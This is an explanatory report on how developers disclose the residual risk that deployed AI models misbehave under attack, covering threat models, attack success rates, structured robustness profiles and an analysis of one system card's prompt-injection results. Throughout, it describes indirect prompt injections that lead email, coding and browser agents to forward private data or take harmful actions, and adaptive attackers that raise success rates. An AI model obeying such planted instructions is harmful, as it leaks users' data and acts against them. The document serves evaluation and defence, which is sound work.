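# Disclosing the residual robustness risk of a deployed AI model

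## What robustness, residual risk and disclosure mean

Residual robustness risk is the risk that an AI system will still misbehave under attack or changed conditions after its developer has put every planned safeguard in place. Developers disclose this risk in documents they publish with a model or send to customers and authorities. These documents vary widely in length, content and intended reader, and specialists disagree about what a good one should contain.

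When an employee asks an email assistant to summarise unread messages, one of them may come from an attacker and contain an instruction to forward the employee's private mail. The assistant sometimes obeys, because current models do not perfectly separate the instructions they should trust from the text they should only read. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, based their tests of Google's Gemini models on this kind of scenario. Attackers have also tried it outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign, which the security company Barracuda made public in October 2026, whose messages contained ordinary bait for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

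Suppose a supplier reports that its assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 1% of tests, and a company with 300 employees must decide whether to connect it to company mail. If the rate holds in use and an attacker sends every employee a message with hidden instructions, about three of the messages will work. But the rate may not hold if the supplier tested against an old list of attacks, or with a mail filter that the company does not have. The 1% also counts every successful attack equally, whether the assistant forwards a newsletter or the payroll.

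### A claim with four parts

Robustness is the ability of a model or system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, by accident or by attack. Nobody can test that ability in general. Based on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats robustness as a specific claim that a developer makes. The claim names the system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will do so, and an acceptance criterion (the result that counts as good enough). The tester should set that criterion before the test.

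For the email assistant, such a claim might cover this version with its mail filter on and permission to send messages (the system). It would state that the assistant will send private data to an address the user did not name (the behaviour) in at most one of 1,000 test scenarios (the criterion) when an attacker can plant text in incoming mail and revise it up to 50 times (the condition). A buyer could test this claim and find it false, which is not possible with "our assistant is robust".

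Changing any one of the four parts, such as the system, can change the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. In tests that involved legal filings and privileged mail, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time when the model ran in Anthropic's agent software and 12.5% when it ran in OpenClaw, a different agent program. The gap is modest, but a claim that named only the model would not show it.

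The behaviour needs the same care. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on web pages that contained hidden instructions, most of them collected from real websites. Some models recognised the instructions when asked to look for them but followed the same instructions while carrying out a user's task. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do. A low attack success rate can also mislead. In the DTap tests, attacks on OSS-120B succeeded in 30.9% of cases, against 58% to 66% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers attributed the lower rate to the model's limited context, which made it miss the planted text. An upgrade that gave the model a longer context would remove that protection.

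Test conditions matter most. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence of robustness under one type of change does not establish robustness under another. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. It reports tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous October. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks. An adaptive attack is one that someone adjusts in response to the defence it faces, rather than taking it from a fixed list. Newer agents show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that the collected instructions succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when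 replayed unchanged. After a program rewrote them in light of each agent's responses, they succeeded on 78.79% of tasks on average, and up to 95.41%.

A model can also be less safe under attack than in ordinary use. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) grades the same systems on the same hazards twice, once with plain prompts and once with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and treats the drop in safety as a separate property to measure.

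Acceptance criteria have received less attention. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pass any test, which is one reason for outsiders to publish their own thresholds. The research organisation FAR.AI did so in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets a minimal standard for safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

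### Attack and accident

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. A malware detector needs it because an attacker can alter a malicious file until the detector lets it through. Non-adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand unintended changes, such as noise, sensor wear, or data that differ from the training data. An image classifier needs it if its camera will be used in bad weather. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when its images contain random noise of a stated severity. Blur, fog and changed lighting each need a separate test.

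Robustness to attacks and robustness to unfamiliar data need different evidence. Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, describe the first as concerning the worst outcome among all plausible changes, and the second as concerning performance on a different, though not necessarily the worst, set of inputs. Fog does not adapt to the classifier, so if the test images resemble the weather the camera will encounter, the average error in the test is a fair estimate of the error on the road. An attacker looks for the failures that the average hides, so even a large sample of past attacks may be of little help in predicting the next one.

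### Threat models, success rates and what remains

Any adversarial test depends on a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and can try. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the user's request but can alter material that the assistant will fetch. The attacker may know what the user usually asks for, but does not know the private data in advance. While preparing the attack, the attacker can query the model and see its answers, and in some tests also the probabilities the model assigns to them. Giving the attacker less knowledge or access lowers the measured risk without improving the assistant.

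Developers' reports often describe two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards, typically to obtain harmful content. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction between attacks by a system's primary user and attacks through outside resources that the model consumes. Defences against one kind of attack don't necessarily help with the other. A model that refuses every harmful request may still forward an email on an attacker's instruction, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request.

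The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of either attack attempts or tested scenarios in which the attacker gets the unwanted behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met a test of concealment. Rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant, with every failed attempt included in the denominator. Shi and colleagues instead searched for the single best message and measured the share of 500 test conversations in which it worked. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of their three search methods achieved a success rate above 70% in every setting. Because the two kinds of rate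 can't be converted into each other, a buyer who compared 0.5% with 70% would learn almost nothing about which system is safer.

Repeated attempts raise the success rate further. When CAISI tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would be almost certain to succeed, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. The tasks also differed greatly in harm, from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom, which is why CAISI recommends reporting results for each task as well as the average. For safeguards more broadly, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had 10 attempts.

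A safeguard is any measure that reduces harmful behaviour, such as safety training, a classifier that blocks requests, or limits on who may use a system or what it may access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all planned safeguards are in place. NIST's *residual risk* glossary entry collects similar definitions from computer security. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so it depends not only on the attack success rate but also on how many people will attack and what a hijacked assistant can access. The supplier's 1% implies a different risk if the assistant can pay invoices than if it can only read mail.

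Researchers agree that some risk remains. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both human experts and automated attacks consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, although developers have significantly raised the effort this takes. Shi and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can claim a model is truly robust, because nobody can list all possible attacks. A developer can still disclose the remaining risk, which ranges from weaknesses it knows about and accepts to failures that no one has yet found.

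### How disclosure documents arose

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document that accompanies a model. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a model card gives the model's intended uses and predictable unintended ones, its performance for different groups of people and settings, its training and evaluation data, and caveats. *FactSheets* (2018), by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, proposed a standard document based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which many industries use, often voluntarily, to describe a product's origins and the tests it has undergone. The provider of an AI service would fill in a similar sheet on the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, and customers would examine it.

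Meta introduced system cards in February 2022, arguing that models seldom work alone and that a card for each model leaves out what the whole product does. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 Meta cards that explain to general readers how systems such as the Facebook and Instagram feeds rank content. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the same term for technical reports on a new model's capabilities, safety tests and attack results. This report follows their usage, so a system card here means the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Microsoft and Google publish comparable material under other names.

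No common form for model cards emerged. Meta's card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source, while its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA observed that such differences make comparison difficult and make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding information or does not have it. This is a serious defect for robustness disclosure, because a missing result may mean that the model did badly on the test or that nobody ran it.

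### Who reads a disclosure, and what they must decide

Buyers must decide whether to adopt a system and what permissions to give it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that a list of known weaknesses lets buyers add their own controls, such as a human check before the system acts. The company with 300 employees might let the assistant read mail but require a person to approve anything it sends.

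Developers who build on the model have to work out which of the original safeguards will remain effective in their own product and which tests to repeat. They may need different figures than buyers do. For example, Google tested the core Gemini model without the additional guardrails of the public service. Those results are useful to a developer who will build new software around the bare model, but they overstate the danger for someone who buys the finished assistant.

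Regulators decide whether the evidence supports a developer's claims and whether to investigate or intervene, sometimes under laws that specify what the developer must report. Members of the public decide whether to trust a service and whether to object to risks that others have accepted for them. A customer who writes to the company, for example, did not choose the assistant that reads the letters. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long model and system cards, though important, were not serving users or affected communities. Attackers can also read anything disclosed to the public.

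These needs lead to four views of good disclosure. Supporters of a robustness profile want a fixed set of fields that gives results for each condition, with their scope, uncertainty and limits, so that readers can find and compare them. Supporters of an argued risk report want the developer to reason from the evidence to a conclusion about harm, as in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Supporters of graded findings would rank weaknesses by seriousness and give the details mainly to regulators and other overseers, because a public list also helps attackers. Supporters of continuous reporting rely on post-deployment monitoring and reassessment triggers. Post-deployment monitoring is the planned observation of a released system for failures, attacks and changed conditions. Reassessment triggers are changes, specified in advance, that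 invalidate an earlier result until someone repeats the test.

They differ most on two questions of fact. The first is whether tests before release predict the risk that remains in use. If they predict it badly, even a complete profile of test results won't describe that risk well, and disclosure has to rely more on monitoring. The second is whether readers such as the buyer make better decisions with a structured form than with well-argued prose.

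## The case for a structured robustness profile

If a buyer asks two suppliers how their email assistants cope with hidden instructions, one may send a success rate while the other describes a filter. Even if both answers are honest, the buyer can't tell which assistant is safer. Supporters of a structured profile want both suppliers to fill in the same fields, including the number of attempts the attacker had, so the buyer can compare the systems line by line.

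The same form shows what is missing. An empty cell beside "attachments" shows that nobody tested them, which a page of prose about a filter can leave out. The buyer can then ask why the supplier skipped the test. Fixed fields also give outsiders specific claims to check and dispute. However, developers filled in model cards so differently that NTIA found them hard to compare. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the precedent when it argues that model cards and IBM's FactSheets have already shown that standard documentation makes systems comparable and claims open to challenge. The history supports a stricter form, whose fields developers can't redefine.

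Ordinary reporting usually omits at least one of the few settings needed to rerun a test, such as the maximum length of the model's output. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects published test results, about 102,000 of them for 5,816 models. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, the outside parties' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained practically none. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, and a reader can't tell why without the settings.

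The tool may account for part of the gap. Reuel and colleagues also report a median documentation completeness of 10.7% per benchmark, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card in their sources. A typical benchmark therefore scored low partly because the tool had no card to read.

### What each field must hold

A profile for the email assistant needs about ten fields. No standard prescribes exactly this list, but nearly every field has support in the audit requirements of Owotogbe and colleagues or the minimum content that Hsu and colleagues set for an agent's profile.

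The profile starts with the system's version and configuration, because every other entry depends on them. Hsu and colleagues would record the model and its version, the software that runs it as an agent, its tools and credentials, where it runs, who is responsible for it, and when this configuration was in use. A supplier that names only the model can pass off a test on a read-only copy as evidence about a live assistant that sends email. The entry should describe the system as it runs, not just as planned. If company policy limits the assistant to read-only access but its credential allows writing, the profile should record the conflict.

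When a supplier fills in the behaviour and acceptance criterion, an average can hide a serious failure. An assistant could complete 98% of its tasks and still leak payroll data, so Hsu and colleagues set floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that a good average cannot offset. In one of their examples, a coding agent fails if it attempts a single catastrophic action during the tests. The criterion should also cover usefulness. An assistant that refuses to open any mail would pass every test for hidden instructions, which is why Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to check whether a gain in robustness has made something else worse.

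Each condition tested needs its own row in the profile, with its severity stated. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) tested software that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity, adding random noise to the recordings at six strengths. Under the heaviest noise, the detector caught 36% of seizures and raised 1.5 false alarms a day. Under weaker noise, it caught 57% and raised 16.7 false alarms a day. A hospital that saw one combined score would learn only that heavy noise made the detector worse, not that a badly attached sensor might lead to fewer false alarms and more missed seizures.

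For attacks, the row must also give the threat model, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. A percentage alone could come from old attacks or from new ones written for the model, and the two gave very different results in CAISI's tests. Stating the effort also helps, because "no successful attacks" is much weaker evidence after an afternoon's work than after a month's.

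The profile should report results as counts with a range of uncertainty, for example 6 failures in 600 scenarios rather than "1%". Models can respond differently to the same input, so the tester should also repeat runs and report how much the outcome varies. The profile should give each result with and without safeguards. If the assistant fails in 1% of scenarios with its mail filter on and in 16% with it off, a buyer whose mail system can't use the filter knows that the 1% figure doesn't apply. Comparing the two figures also shows whether the filter works. Practitioners told Owotogbe and colleagues that the presence of a safeguard does not establish robustness, and a profile that lists safeguards without this comparison may lead readers to assume that it does.

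The profile needs to give a reason for each condition that wasn't tested, because readers otherwise tend to assume that the model passed. The supplier may have lacked time or access, or may believe that the condition can't arise. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that auditors justify such exclusions and narrow their conclusions wherever a lack of money or computing power cut the testing short.

Known failures need a status as well as a description, because problems without a recorded status get forgotten. A failure may still be open, the supplier may have fixed it and repeated the test, or a named person may have accepted the risk. The supplier can name the kind of failure and its consequence without explaining how to cause it.

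Many assistants depend on outside components, such as another company's model or cloud service. The profile should list them and say what the supplier could not inspect. If the other company updates its model, the supplier's results may no longer hold, even if the supplier changed nothing. Shared components also spread failures. Some banks build many agents on one internal platform, and Hsu and colleagues would give that platform its own profile. If the platform profile's central claim turns out to be false, the profiles of all the agents built on the platform become void.

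A separate entry should name the uses that the test results do not support. For example, a supplier may have tested an email assistant thoroughly for reading mail and drafting replies. If a buyer then lets it pay invoices, the results do not show how robust it is for that task, even though it reads the same mail as before.

The profile ends with its date, the tester's identity and the events that should trigger a reassessment. Owotogbe and colleagues want readers to know who chose and paid the tester, and whether the tester had helped to build the system. Sensible triggers include a new model version, a new tool, wider permissions and the removal of a filter. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, the profile also expires after a month even if nothing has changed. Repeating every test after every small update would be wasteful, as one practitioner in the audit study warned, so the supplier should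 list the changes that could plausibly alter the result. Monitoring after release should detect those changes.

### How to state a limit

Many disclosures contain some version of the sentence "the model may be vulnerable to attacks". It is true of every model, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them or decide what to do with one. With invented figures, a usable version for the email assistant might read:

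> Version 4.2, with the mail filter on, sent private data to an outside address in 6 of 600 test scenarios (95% interval: 0.4% to 2.2%). With the filter off, it did so in 96 of 600. Attackers could plant text in the body of an email and revise it up to 50 times. The supplier did not test attachments, images or calendar invitations. These results do not support letting the assistant send mail without a person's approval.

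A buyer can act on nearly every part of this disclosure by keeping the filter on, blocking attachments until someone has tested them, and requiring approval for outgoing mail. A rival or regulator can repeat the test and dispute the count.

The worked examples of Hsu and colleagues are good models for the part about untested conditions. One describes an agent that sorts a bank's alerts about suspicious transactions. The claim covers two patterns of money laundering among retail customers, and the statement of limits lists what it excludes: laundering through trade, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions, and any set-up with looser controls. A compliance officer can compare that list with the bank's own cases, but could do almost nothing with a shorter statement such as "Performance may vary on other types of financial crime."

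### Rates, bounds and guarantees

Readers also need to know what kind of evidence supports a number. A measured rate is the result observed in the tests, such as 6 failures in 600. A statistical bound is a limit, inferred from those tests, on how high the true rate could be. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Owotogbe and colleagues accept all three as measures of robustness, but each supports a very different claim.

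The difference matters most when testing reveals no failures. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate b compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − b)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly b = 3/n. Passing 1,000 tests without a failure therefore supports the claim that the true rate is below 0.3%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a supplier needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

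Even that calculation assumes the tests are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If a tester made 600 scenarios by rewording 20 emails, those scenarios may provide little more evidence than 20 tests would. The bound also applies only to the attack method used in the tests, so a profile should name that method beside the bound.

A formal guarantee avoids this problem within its limits. A proof might establish that no change to an image can alter a classifier's answer as long as every pixel stays within a stated distance of its original value. That covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, but not a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign if they fall outside the stated distance. Such proofs can also require a lot of computing. For an email assistant, it is hard even to state what should be proved, because that requires a mathematical definition of all the emails an attacker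 might write and of what it would mean to handle each one properly.

Suppliers of agents can sometimes make a firm claim about access instead. Hsu and colleagues distinguish actions that a policy prohibits from actions that the software makes unavailable. An assistant with no tool for sending mail can't email the payroll, whatever its instructions are. A single counterexample would refute such a claim, although the claim isn't a proof about the model and fails if the software is misconfigured. A buyer may find it more useful than a low attack success rate.

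### What practitioners think an audit should cover

In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of what a robustness audit should include. They had found no earlier study that drew such requirements from the literature and put them to practitioners. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. On a five-point scale, 128 practitioners rated every requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were in agreement and 5.92% in disagreement. Every requirement received at least 71.88% agreement, and the one on documenting risks, evidence and conclusions received 86.72%, the third-highest figure. After two practitioners pointed out that no requirement covered components from other companies, the researchers added a 44th, which was not rated because the survey had closed.

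This is only evidence of what people think of the requirements. Nobody used them in a real audit, so the study can't show that audits that follow them find more failures, or that two auditors who follow them reach the same conclusion. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. About 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied. Few people will disagree that an audit should check its data or document its findings, and the researchers concede that such worthy aims may have drawn favourable ratings.

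The written comments, which led to 394 refinements, are more informative. Respondents repeatedly raised the balance between standardisation and flexibility. They wanted common terms and reporting expectations, but did not want everyone to have to use the same tools and methods. One respondent also warned against overburdening low-risk systems. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that standards should specify what a developer must show to support a claim, and leave the choice of tests and thresholds to each domain. This favours a profile with fixed fields over a single compulsory benchmark.

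### Four proposed templates

*AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) is the oldest and broadest of the current proposals. It sorts the risks of an AI system into nine categories, one of which combines performance and robustness. Sherman and Eisenberg used public information to profile five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot. A summary table shows which risks apply to the product, with a tick beside those its developer has taken steps to mitigate. Mitigation is judged relative to a model trained for performance alone, so a tick shows that the developer has made some effort but doesn't show how much risk is left. Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledge that yes-or-no marks give a remote risk the same weight as a likely one and could mislead readers. The table is close to useless for a buyer who wants to know the residual risk, although the accompanying text may help.

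Agent Reliability Profiles come much nearer to the fields described above. Mike Hsu, their lead author, once headed the US agency that supervises national banks, and the proposal reads like the work of a supervisor. Each profile covers one agent as one institution has set it up. Its scope has five parts, which Hsu and colleagues write as

S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is how much the agent does without a person, O is the setting it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. Evidence can contradict any of these. A bank may claim that a person approves every important action, for example, but the claim fails if the approval logs show that people click "approve" without reading.

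The profile also shows how good the evidence is, using three assurance levels. At the first, the bank compiles its own documents and settings but runs no tests. At the second, the bank itself tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor does. The autonomy, the setting, the actions and the controls are each rated separately, and the lowest of the four ratings is the overall level. An independent test of the agent's permissions therefore can't make a claim about human approval seem better supported when the only evidence for that claim is the bank's own statement. Each entry also has a label for its source, which can be "absent".

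The proposal is still a working draft, and no institution has tried it. Its test scenarios include hidden instructions in outside material, but its minimum content has no field for what an attacker knows or how many attempts they get. Hsu and colleagues leave the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks, so a robustness profile would have to add this threat model.

Evaluation Cards reduce the work of filling in forms. Reuel and colleagues fill most fields automatically from existing records and show readers which ones remain empty. A specialist sees the names of the missing settings, while a policymaker reads that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The tool gives no grades. However, it covers AI benchmarks in general and checks only for the settings needed to rerun a test, which is a lower standard than a full account of an attack.

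By contrast, the seizure-detector proposal covers a single task in depth. Mohammadi and Zarei specify 14 kinds of disturbance, from a disconnected electrode to a deliberate attack, and test most of them at several severities. They supply a model card and a checklist so that different groups can compare results. So far they have demonstrated the method on one detector. The proposal can be this specific because people who record brain activity know what usually goes wrong with the equipment. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose assistant, whose users may connect it to almost anything.

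Comparability thus limits how widely a form can be used. Two seizure detectors tested against the same 14 disturbances can be ranked on each of them, but a form listing those disturbances is useless for an email assistant. A form general enough for both can fix the fields but must leave experts in each area to choose the conditions. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues think their scheme could work outside finance, but only if specialists in each new area rewrite the details.

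### Box-ticking and unlisted failures

A developer can fill in every cell and still disclose very little. Reuel and colleagues' completeness score would not reveal this, because it measures whether a field has content, not whether the work behind it was rigorous. They also note that such forms are burdensome to fill in and that few have been widely adopted. Hsu and colleagues add that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their own systems favourably.

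Supporters reply that these are reasons to make the entries harder to fake. Hsu and colleagues would treat a claim without evidence as if it had not been made, and would show readers whether the developer or an outsider ran the tests. A developer can also be evasive in prose, which has no blank cell to show what was left out. This answer seems right, but it depends on someone checking the entries, and a small supplier may not be able to afford independent testing.

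Failures that have no cell in the form are a harder problem. In the audit study, a list drawn from 74 papers omitted components from other companies until two practitioners noticed. Readers may assume that a completed form covers everything that matters, though trials are needed to test whether they do. Developers may also concentrate on the listed conditions and neglect the rest, as schools do when they teach to the test.

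The form can include an open field for failures that fit nowhere else, and the people who maintain it can revise it as new failures come to light. For comparisons between institutions, Hsu and colleagues propose hidden test scenarios that change over time, which makes it harder to prepare only for the test. None of these measures helps with a failure that no one has found. For such failures, the developer can only report who searched, for how long and with what access, and the buyer cannot judge from a table of results how much confidence that search deserves.

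## One company's published figures set out as a profile

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives enough detail on indirect prompt injection to fill in much of a robustness profile. The results are spread over nine pages, and most of the percentages are hard to interpret without the conditions given elsewhere on those pages.

Anthropic supplies the same model as Fable 5.1 for general use and, with looser safeguards, as Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations. The tests covered several surfaces, meaning the kinds of environment where an agent reads outside content and acts on it. A coding agent works on software files, a tool-using agent calls other programs, a computer-use agent operates a computer through its ordinary screen, and a browser agent visits web pages.

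| Surface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Protection against injection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use together | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 1, 10 or 15 | None added | 0.1% | 0.7% within 10 attempts, 1.0% within 15 (estimated probabilities) |
| Coding | Automated attacker | 200 | None added | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
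| Coding | Automated attacker | 200 | Probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger automated attacker | 200 | None added | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger automated attacker | 200 | Probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Automated attacker | 200 | None added | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Automated attacker | 200 | Probes | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 | None added | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
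| Browser use | Attacks developed against an older model | 10 | Probes and action classifier | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The first row comes from an external benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked against several models and replayed them in 37 scenarios. It also built Shade, the automated attacker, which learns from its successes and failures. For the first coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1, so Shade had adapted to the scenarios but not to the model under test. The stronger version trained for longer, on more varied attacks.

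Probes scan tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser test, Anthropic combined them with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and it calls this combination auto mode. Separate classifiers that guard against misuse in cybersecurity and biology were on in every test.

### What each figure hides when quoted alone

A supplier could honestly quote any of three attack success rates for coding, which range from less than 1% to more than half. In the external benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 0.3% of the time. Shade succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts, and the stronger version of Shade on 56.87%.

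The choice of attacker changes which model looks safer. Against the first Shade, 2.68% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned before it answered, a much lower rate than Fable 5.1's. Against the stronger Shade, the rate for Opus 5 was 90.93%, far higher than Fable 5.1's. Both rankings are correct, but a buyer who saw only one would not know that a different attacker reverses it.

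The overall benchmark figure of 1.0% after 15 attempts is an average across surfaces with very different rates, including 4.1% for computer use and 0.0% for tool use. An email assistant that reads mail through a software connection belongs under tool use, so the 0.0% applies to the company with 300 employees, but it covers only a fixed set of attacks. The tests with Shade covered coding and computer use, so the company has no result for tool use against an attacker that had learned from the scenarios.

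The interpretation of other figures depends on whether the reader looks at the attempt-level or scenario-level rate, shown in the last two columns of the table. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, down from 38. Probes made each attempt less likely to work but gave little protection against an attacker with 200 attempts.

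Computer use shows the same problem at a very low success rate. With or without the probes, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), but they occurred in two of only 14 scenarios, or one in seven.

Which rate matters depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact target and risk being detected with each retry, which is a good reason not to read 38 of 40 as a forecast. This is less reassuring about attacks on many people at once. As Anthropic also points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and each recipient's assistant gives the attack another chance even though no one receives the email twice.

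Finally, the browser figure of 2.64% comes from a test in Claude Cowork without the probes. Cowork always runs the probes for its customers, so the figure overstates their risk. The zero beside it doesn't measure the risk of a product without those safeguards.

### Success after repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

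P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With the benchmark's published rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 1.0% after 10 attempts and 1.5% after 15. Anthropic reports 0.7% and 1.0%. An attacker therefore seems to gain less from repetition than the formula predicts.

The gap comes from rounding. Anthropic also gives the underlying counts, which add up to five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Putting 0.07% into the formula gives the reported 0.7% and 1.0%. But the match doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, because at such a low rate the formula gives roughly k times p, and five successes are too few to reveal a pattern.

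Rounding can't explain the gap between the formula's predictions and the results for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. Its published rates were 0.6% after one attempt, 4.9% after 10 and 6.5% after 15, while the formula predicts 5.8% after 10 and 8.6% after 15. Even if Anthropic had rounded 0.6% up from 0.55%, the prediction after 15 attempts would still be 7.9%. For Opus 5, the formula predicts at least 5.1% after 15 attempts, allowing for rounding, and the reported rate was 4.8%.

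The most likely reason is that successes cluster in particular scenarios, as they clustered in particular tasks when CAISI repeated its attacks. Suppose that attacks succeed on 20% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts an 18% chance of at least one success within 10 attempts. The true average is about 9%, because only the weak scenario contributes. Differences in success rate between scenarios always push the average below the formula's prediction, as long as attempts within each scenario are independent.

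The gaps are larger in the other tests. At 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed in all 40 coding scenarios, but the attacks failed in nine. In the browser test without safeguards, the formula predicts successes in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, and Anthropic found them in 10. VentureBeat reported that in a computer-use test, attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of success would have passed 99% by the 25th.

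Clustering means that most scenarios are safer than the average rate suggests, but a few are much more dangerous, and a buyer can't tell which from the average. A supplier who publishes only p leaves out what the buyer needs to know to switch off the weak uses and keep the others.

The Fable 5 figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Anthropic gives a benchmark rate of 0.6% after one attempt, but it also gives two rates for runs of the same benchmark, 1.13% where an older model answered and 1.43% where Fable 5 answered itself. No average of those two rates can be as low as 0.6%. Anthropic must therefore have counted or weighted the runs differently, and a reader can't tell how much of the gap from the formula this explains.

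### What no success in 1,100 attempts establishes

With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 browser attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (110 scenarios with 10 attempts each). By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3/1,100, or about 0.3%, if n is the number of attempts, and 3/110, or about 2.7%, if n is the number of scenarios.

The lower bound is for the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and it assumes that all 1,100 trials are independent. The higher bound is for the share of similar scenarios in which an attacker with 10 attempts would succeed at least once, and it assumes only that the 110 scenarios are independent of each other.

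Repeated attempts on one scenario aren't independent because the task, page layout and safeguards, which largely decide the outcome, are the same each time. If the action classifier recognises the harmful step once, it will probably recognise it all 10 times, so the tester learns little from the nine failures after the first. The run without safeguards supports this, since its 29 successes all fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios. The 1,100 attempts are therefore worth more than 110 independent tests but probably far fewer than 1,100, so a cautious buyer should use 2.7%.

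Small differences between such results also mean little. With auto mode on, one attack succeeded against Fable 5 and none succeeded against Fable 5.1, which is no basis for preferring the newer model. The difference without safeguards, 6.04% for Fable 5 and 2.64% for Fable 5.1, is better evidence.

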